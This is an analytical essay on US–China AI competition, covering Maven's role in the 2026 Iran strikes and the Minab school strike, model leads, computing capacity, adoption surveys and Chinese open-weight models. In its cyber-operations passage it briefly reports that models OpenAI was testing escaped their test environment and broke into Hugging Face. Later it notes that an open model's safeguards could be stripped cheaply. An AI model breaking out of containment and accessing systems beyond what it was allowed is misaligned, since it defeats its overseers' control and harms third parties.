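On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Stanley put the American total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. Maven lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging in one program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, as Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains.

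General-purpose language models also played some part. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reported on a court filing in which the US government said it had used Grok to enable strikes on Iran. The government was defending a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company in a lawsuit at the time, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. The filing is good evidence that a chatbot's underlying model can be used in military operations within a few years of its invention, but not that a higher-ranked model would have made the strikes more effective.

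The number of targets struck also measures output. Nearly nine months later, O'Connor wrote, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) similarly argues that strategic air power failed in Iran even with AI's help.

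This is a fair criticism of the strategy, but it doesn't show that Maven failed. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what their designers intended. Software can help an air force hit its chosen targets even if hitting them doesn't win the war. Measuring Maven's contribution would require knowing how many of those targets the same forces would have hit without it, and how many of the hits were mistakes.

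In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy was below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, according to the same Pentagon data, which Air Force Times cites and which dates from 2024 or earlier. The software has probably improved since then. The figures also compare Maven with analysts, but a commander needs to know whether analysts do better with Maven than without it.

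### Why did the United States bomb a school?

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in all, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died.

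The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Almost every account agrees that the American military relied on information from before the fence went up, but the accounts differ on why nobody caught the error.

Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI. Public information showed a school on the site, and newer images showed a new wall and a separate entrance. But reviewers who didn't compare the newer images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was a military target.

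CNN's sources described something closer to recklessness. Three of them said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). On this account, the platform for developing targets contained alerts about the problem, and its users went ahead anyway.

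Bloomberg's account gives AI a larger role. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the Minab strike. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that a human had probably made the final decision.

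These accounts can be compatible, because a person can approve a strike and still have relied too much on the software that proposed it. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers, KEYT reported. If so, all of these causes could have contributed. As of late October the Pentagon had not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered.

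The speed of planning probably made checking harder, whatever the exact cause. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to check a target properly. Checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts. If software cuts planning to minutes and the number of analysts stays the same or falls, checking becomes the slowest step, and commanders in a hurry will be tempted to skip it. Higher speed also does more harm even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in 1,000 were a civilian building that the database listed as military, 13,000 strikes would hit 13 such buildings.

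A better language model would not have helped if it had received the same outdated record, though it might have if somebody had set it up to look for contradictions. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious targets for human review. But if CNN's sources are right, Maven's users already had warnings, and the military also needs a rule that stops a strike until somebody has dealt with them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for lacking a different rule, which would require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians.

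### Does a lead of a few months matter?

The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over open Chinese models at roughly three to six months and calls it "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the publication that most projects get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. They need clean data, clear authority and connections to old systems that were not designed for AI.

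Maven's history supports this. The Pentagon started the original Project Maven in 2017 but did not decide to make the system a permanent programme until 2026. No chatbot from 2017 would be useful to the programme today.

But adoption has sometimes been much faster. GenAI.mil reached 1.7 million users within about nine months of its launch in December 2025, and Maven doubled its users in about eight months. Building a platform, collecting the data and persuading commanders to trust it may take years, but an army that has done this can replace the underlying model much faster. A lead of a few months in AI models could therefore matter more in 2027 than it did in 2020.

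Cyber operations are the best case for the view that a lead in AI matters. On the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, puts the American lead at six to nine months and says that it "really matters" for advanced cyber capabilities. Sasha Baker, who holds the same post at OpenAI, estimates about six months. Their companies sell models to governments and compete with Chinese laboratories, so both speakers have reasons to stress the value of a lead.

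Their argument is still plausible, because a cyber unit can skip several slow steps. It doesn't have to build a new weapon or retrain thousands of soldiers, and it can often practise on a copy of the software it plans to attack. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Polyakova, the clean-up needed a capable model with relaxed safety limits, and GLM-5.2 was the one that worked. Z.ai had released that model only in June, so the defenders were using it for serious work within weeks of its release.

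A military operation is harder than a private company's emergency, however, because a military unit also needs legal authority, knowledge of the enemy's network and enough secure computers to run the model. It would also face live defenders, who were missing from the simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked. Fewer of these obstacles apply to software agents that only help staff search files or write code, and armies may adopt them as fast as companies do.

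How much a lead in model quality helps a military depends on how quickly each side puts its models into service. Suppose an American model is six months ahead of its Chinese rival, but the American military takes eight months to approve a new model and the Chinese military takes two. Both militaries will start using equally good models in the same month. If each country's cyber unit can instead adopt a new model in two weeks, the American unit will have the better one for the full six months.

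## What shows whether AI is spreading through an economy?

A country gains economically from AI only when people use it to do work better, faster or more cheaply. Evidence of this is harder to collect than votes on chatbot answers.

### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case for looking at use rather than invention. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he distinguishes a state's innovation capacity, its ability to produce breakthroughs, from its diffusion capacity, its ability to spread innovations through its economy. Most debate about technological power concerns innovation capacity, but Ding thinks diffusion capacity deserves more weight.

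The argument applies to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries and makes other inventions more valuable. Each industry may gain only modestly, so the total gain depends on how many industries adopt it. Widespread adoption requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs. Ding therefore expects the leading economy to be the one whose education and training systems produce such engineers in large numbers.

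Ding tested this against three industrial revolutions in a 2024 book. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the book and includes his reply. In the first revolution, Britain pulled ahead because its many engineers, some of whom learned from night lectures at mechanics' institutes, brought machines into one trade after another. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the more celebrated chemical industry, but the United States gained more because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread across its factories. In the 1980s, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but Japan didn't overtake the United States, in Ding's account, because computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy.

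Ding applied the theory to AI and concluded that the United States was better placed than China because it had a broader base of software engineers and wider adoption by firms. Ding complained that American policymakers were instead fixated on keeping the newest inventions from leaking to China.

The main objection is that the theory works only in hindsight. Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, points out that officials can use it only if they can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding replies that patents give early signs, since one can count the classes of technology whose patents mention an invention. This helps a little, but patents show where inventors hope to use a technology rather than where it will be profitable. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen have a related worry, that calling a country's training system effective because the technology spread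 there doesn't explain why it spread.

The Japanese case is also weaker evidence than it seems. David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up, because it had far fewer people. Ding answers that Japan's output per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent. But Ding also puts Japan's population at about half of America's, which would make its total output only about 43 percent of America's. The 71 percent figure probably reflects market exchange rates when the yen was very strong. Kang's point therefore stands for the size of the economy, but population can't explain why productivity took off in America in the 1990s and not in Japan. Ding's book also compares computerisation across many countries, so the theory doesn't depend on Japan alone.

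### How many AI workers can a country run?

Lennart Heim of RAND, an American research organisation, shares Ding's doubts about leaderboards but would count chips. In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), first published that April, Heim predicted that China would probably match American models within the year and argued that this would matter less than people feared. American companies use only a fraction of their computing capacity to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can still put enough of them into one project to produce an excellent model. Leaderboards compare these flagship models but can't show how many copies a country can run.

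Heim asks readers to think of AI systems as "virtual employees". The number of them that a country can run at once is roughly

N = fC / k

where C is the country's total computing capacity, f is the share it uses for running models rather than for training and research, and k is the capacity that one AI worker needs. If f and k are the same in two countries, the one with ten times the capacity can run ten times as many workers. These workers raise output, some of them do AI research, and the advantage grows.

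By the same formula, a country with less computing capacity could narrow the gap if its firms chose models that needed a third of the computing power for the same work. A rival's six-to-one lead in capacity would then become a two-to-one lead in workers. Much industrial AI needs very little capacity, including the small inspection models that Luong expects to spread through Chinese factories.

Heim's forecast of parity was only partly right. By late 2025, the best Chinese models had caught up on tests where every leading model scored near the maximum, but not on harder ones. In May 2026, CAISI still found DeepSeek's newest model months behind.

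The ratio of capacity is less certain. Heim writes that the United States has roughly ten times as much as China, but the chart in the same article shows 77 percent for the United States and 12 percent for China, or about six to one. The newest evidence compares individual data centres rather than countries. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on a 2023 Nvidia chip, and projects 141,000 in early 2028.

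That makes the largest American site about 14 times as big as Horinger, but China could still have many medium-sized sites. Comparing chip designers has a different flaw. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing capacity as Nvidia, but Nvidia sells worldwide, and Chinese companies also use foreign chips.

Chinese firms also rent chips abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, China has remote access to foreign cloud capacity worth about 1 million H100-equivalents this year and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure equals 12 Horingers, or most of a Colossus 2. Foreign governments could cut off this access in a crisis, but until they do, Chinese firms can run AI workers on the rented capacity. If Chinese firms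 rented 5 of the 77 points that Heim counts as American, the United States would have the use of 72 and China 17, a ratio of about four to one. The United States clearly has much more capacity, but it may not have ten times as much.

A country's computing capacity sets only an upper limit on how much AI its economy can use. An insurance company that hasn't connected a model to its claims files can't use AI to process those claims, however many chips the country has.

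### Why do adoption surveys disagree?

The most direct measure of AI's spread is the share of firms or people using it. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three surveys and finds that they contradict one another. The table adds the US Census Bureau's figures, from Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

| Survey | Date | What it counts | United States | China |
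|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes | July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey | March 2025 | Organisations using AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
| Microsoft | November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| US Census Bureau | December 2025 to May 2026 | Businesses using AI | 17–20% | not covered |

China leads in the first survey and the United States in the third, and they tie in the second. The results differ partly because two of the surveys count organisations and the other counts people. They also depend on what counts as adoption. In the SAS survey, more Chinese organisations were using generative AI, but slightly more American ones had "fully implemented" it, so an official could cite the survey as evidence that either country leads. The surveys also have different dates, and adoption has risen fast. McKinsey's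 figures were once 16 percent for North America and 19 percent for Greater China.

Microsoft's percentages can mislead readers about the total number of users. China has a much larger population, so its lower rate still implies about 150 million working-age users, compared with 58 million in the United States. The rate is the better guide to output per person, while the total is more useful for judging the size of the market and how much data its users generate.

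The Census Bureau's figure looks low beside the other two figures for organisations. Its survey is nationally representative, and most businesses are small. A hypothetical economy might have 90 firms of five people and ten firms of 500. If 10 percent of the small firms and 80 percent of the large ones use AI, then 17 percent of all firms use it, but those firms employ 74 percent of the workforce. The Census Bureau did find more use among large firms, and in the information and finance sectors. A survey of mainly large companies will therefore show much higher adoption than one that covers businesses of all sizes, even if both are accurate.

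None of the headline figures shows how much work people do with AI. A firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its customer service around a model. In a McKinsey survey, 25 percent of respondents in Greater China used AI regularly for work, compared with 15 percent in North America, but North Americans were more likely to use it both at work and at home (42 percent, compared with 31 percent). These categories are hard to compare, and the share of working hours or completed tasks that involve AI would be more informative.

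Physical industry needs its own measures. CSIS reports that China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024, more than five times the American total of 393,700. Many factory robots repeat fixed movements, so the count measures automation rather than AI, but a factory that already has robots and sensors is easier to equip with AI. The United States leads in cloud computing, which makes it easier for offices to adopt new software.

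A RAND study supports the same conclusion. Zhou (2026) reproduces it as *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, a misleading title because the companies develop AI rather than adopt it. Chinese developers concentrate more on robotics, vehicles, manufacturing and energy, and American developers more on software, health care, research and cybersecurity. These differences show what companies are trying to sell, an early sign of diffusion, but not whether factories and hospitals are buying it.

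### Which models do companies use?

Usage shares could show whose models a country's firms depend on, but the use of open-weight models is very hard to measure. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) investigated American companies' use of Chinese models for seven months, taking Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as examples. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, because they run downloaded models. Spending figures can therefore reveal little about how widely firms use the technology, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

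Downloads are another possible measure. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over a year from the leading site for open models. But downloads are free and don't show how much a model is used. One copy may serve millions of customers while another sits unused on a student's laptop. The count also leaves out closed models.

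The companies' own records are much better evidence. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to run an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. A national survey would be far more useful if it recorded the number of tasks and the computing bill for each model instead of whether firms "use AI".

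It would also complicate comparisons between countries. When Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, the United States gets the productivity gain and the computing capacity counts towards Heim's American total, but the model is Chinese. CSIS similarly warns that some of America's success in spreading AI depends on Chinese models.

### From use to productivity

Cost has a large effect on how far AI spreads, but the advertised price of a model is a poor guide to it. What matters to a firm is the cost of a finished task. If m is the price of one attempt, h the cost of checking it and p the chance that it succeeds, then

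cost per completed task = (m + h) / p

provided that the check catches every failure and each new attempt has the same chance. Suppose a strong model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time, while a cheap one costs 10 cents and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If software can check the result for nothing, a finished task costs $1.11 with the strong model and 17 cents with the cheap one. If a person has to check each attempt at a cost of $5, the figures are $6.67 and $8.50, and the cheap model is the more expensive choice.

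This is one reason cheap open-weight models suit high-volume routine work. Saving one cent on each of 250,000 summaries a day adds up to about $900,000 a year. A law firm that has to read every draft carefully would gain much less from a lower price.

Tests of paid work are designed to measure p directly. The best known is GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025. It uses tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare a model's finished work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Arena also relies on comparisons between two answers, but GDPval's judges know the occupation and one of the answers is always a human expert's, so a model that wins half the time is about as good as a professional on those tasks. This is much closer to what an economist wants to know than whether one chatbot beats another.

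In GDPval, the model gets a well-defined task and the files it needs. In an office, someone has to work out what the client wants, find the files, fix mistakes and take responsibility for the result. A high score shows that firms could use a model for certain work, but not that they are using it or saving money by doing so.

The final test is productivity, or how much an economy produces per hour of work. The evidence from companies is mixed so far. PwC's *Empowered by Intelligence, Bound for Innovation* (2026), based on a survey of 1,217 companies worldwide, reports that many of them use AI heavily but have not yet seen measurable returns. PwC sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a reason to stress that most firms could do better, but no obvious reason to understate the gains.

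AI's effect on productivity would be hard to detect in national statistics at this stage. Suppose firms that employ half the workforce use AI for a tenth of their work and save 20 percent of the time on that work. The economy then saves 1 percent of its working hours. Spread over five years, that adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is small compared with its usual variation.

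Growth in total output is also not a reliable sign that AI is spreading. Building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not anybody later uses it productively. CSIS reports that without information-processing equipment and software, a category that includes data centres, the American economy grew by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025.

Ding's theory predicts a long delay of this kind. Drezner recalls that in 1987, shortly before the boom of the 1990s, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Weak productivity figures in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that AI will disappoint. But a theory that allows for decades of delay is hard to prove wrong, and Drezner doubts that politicians will plan so far ahead. Until the productivity figures are clearer, the best officials can do is look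 for gains in particular tasks and check how many firms use AI for them.

### Does Arena do better here?

Arena's votes are more relevant to the spread of AI through an economy than to cyberattacks or war. People tend to use products they like, so the preferences of millions of users are useful market research for a company that wants a chatbot for its customers. Rankings can also show which good models are available to download. The House committees relied on an independent ranking for this purpose. In the latest one they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, which helps explain why American firms choose Chinese ones.

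Popularity on Arena is only part of what leads to a purchase. Arena's voters judge anonymous answers, so they can't take account of the price, the seller's reputation or the contract. An employer has to consider all of these, and whether the model works with the firm's existing software. Employers may also settle for a model well below the top of the leaderboard. If ten models can all summarise a customer's complaint correctly, the cheapest will probably win the contract, even if others rank higher.

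People may also use a popular product without knowing which model it is built on. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified it. People who chose Cursor were unknowingly helping to spread Moonshot's model, and votes on a chatbot site would not have recorded their choice. In the RAND study, only about a fifth of AI developers in either country built foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. Most developers make specialised products, which are the most likely to reach a factory or a hospital.

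### When adoption becomes a security concern

The House report treats the spread of AI through the economy as a danger when the models come from a rival. In it, the Republican chairmen John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

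The chairmen fear that China will use low prices to create dependence and then change the terms. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairmen also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This is a serious concern for companies that use such models to write software, and an ordinary benchmark could easily miss it.

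The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A Chinese company can't switch off weights that an American firm has already downloaded, and the committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Replacement also seems easier. DoorDash told the committees that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. DoorDash has an interest in making replacement sound easy, and a hospital or a water company might find it harder. Even so, the only replacement times the companies gave were far shorter than the years it took to remove Huawei's equipment.

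The report also combines the danger of relying on Chinese models with the danger of attackers using them. It describes break-ins at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 as an "early warning". The attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Stopping Airbnb from using Qwen would not prevent such an attack, because the attacker could still download the weights.

The chairmen say one can no longer assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's judgment in September that Z.ai's newest model was comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, five months after Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Five months is hardly different from six. The change was that a freely available model had reached a dangerous level of ability, and anyone could remove most of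 its safeguards for an estimated $4,400.

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) makes 12 recommendations, which are narrower than its warnings. They would bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with limited waivers. They would also create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would have revealed what Composer 2 was built on. The committees also looked at whether American firms have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, and in response they propose a national effort to build American open-weight models.

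In August, nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups wrote to the US government to oppose limits on Chinese open-weight models, according to People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026). The newspaper, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, presented the letter as a sign of confidence in Chinese AI, but the startups do have a commercial interest in cheap models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects companies to ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". He may be right about many of them, because a firm that picks the cheaper model keeps all the savings while customers and the country bear part of the risk.

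### Months and decades

Over a few months, economic and military strength have to be judged on different evidence. The fact that 58 million Americans use AI doesn't show whether a navy can use it to find submarines, and a country could have excellent military AI even if few of its shops and offices used any. A high adoption rate is also no reason to worry less about next year's cyberattacks. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the diffusion argument was about economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security.

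Over decades the two goals may converge. If wider use of AI raised a country's growth by half a percentage point a year, its economy would be 0.5 percent larger than otherwise after one year and about 10 percent larger after twenty. If the country spent the same share of output on defence, its military budget would also be about 10 percent larger by then. The link could appear sooner in a war lasting several years, because an industry that uses AI and robots well may be able to replace lost drones and missiles faster.

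But governments have to choose to turn wealth into military power. Japan had one of the world's largest economies in the 1990s, and Kang notes that even Shinzo Abe, a later prime minister with a reputation for toughness on China, did not radically increase defence spending. Wei and Solingen point out that countries that are good at spreading technology don't always become geopolitical leaders. Ding's history is better evidence that diffusion makes a country rich than that it makes a country powerful.

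The two time horizons can also justify opposite policies on the same model. Keeping Chinese models out of power-grid control software would reduce a security risk at little economic cost. But if no American startup could use them, AI would spread more slowly, at least until an American model offered similar quality at a similar price, and the country would lose some of its future strength if Ding is right.
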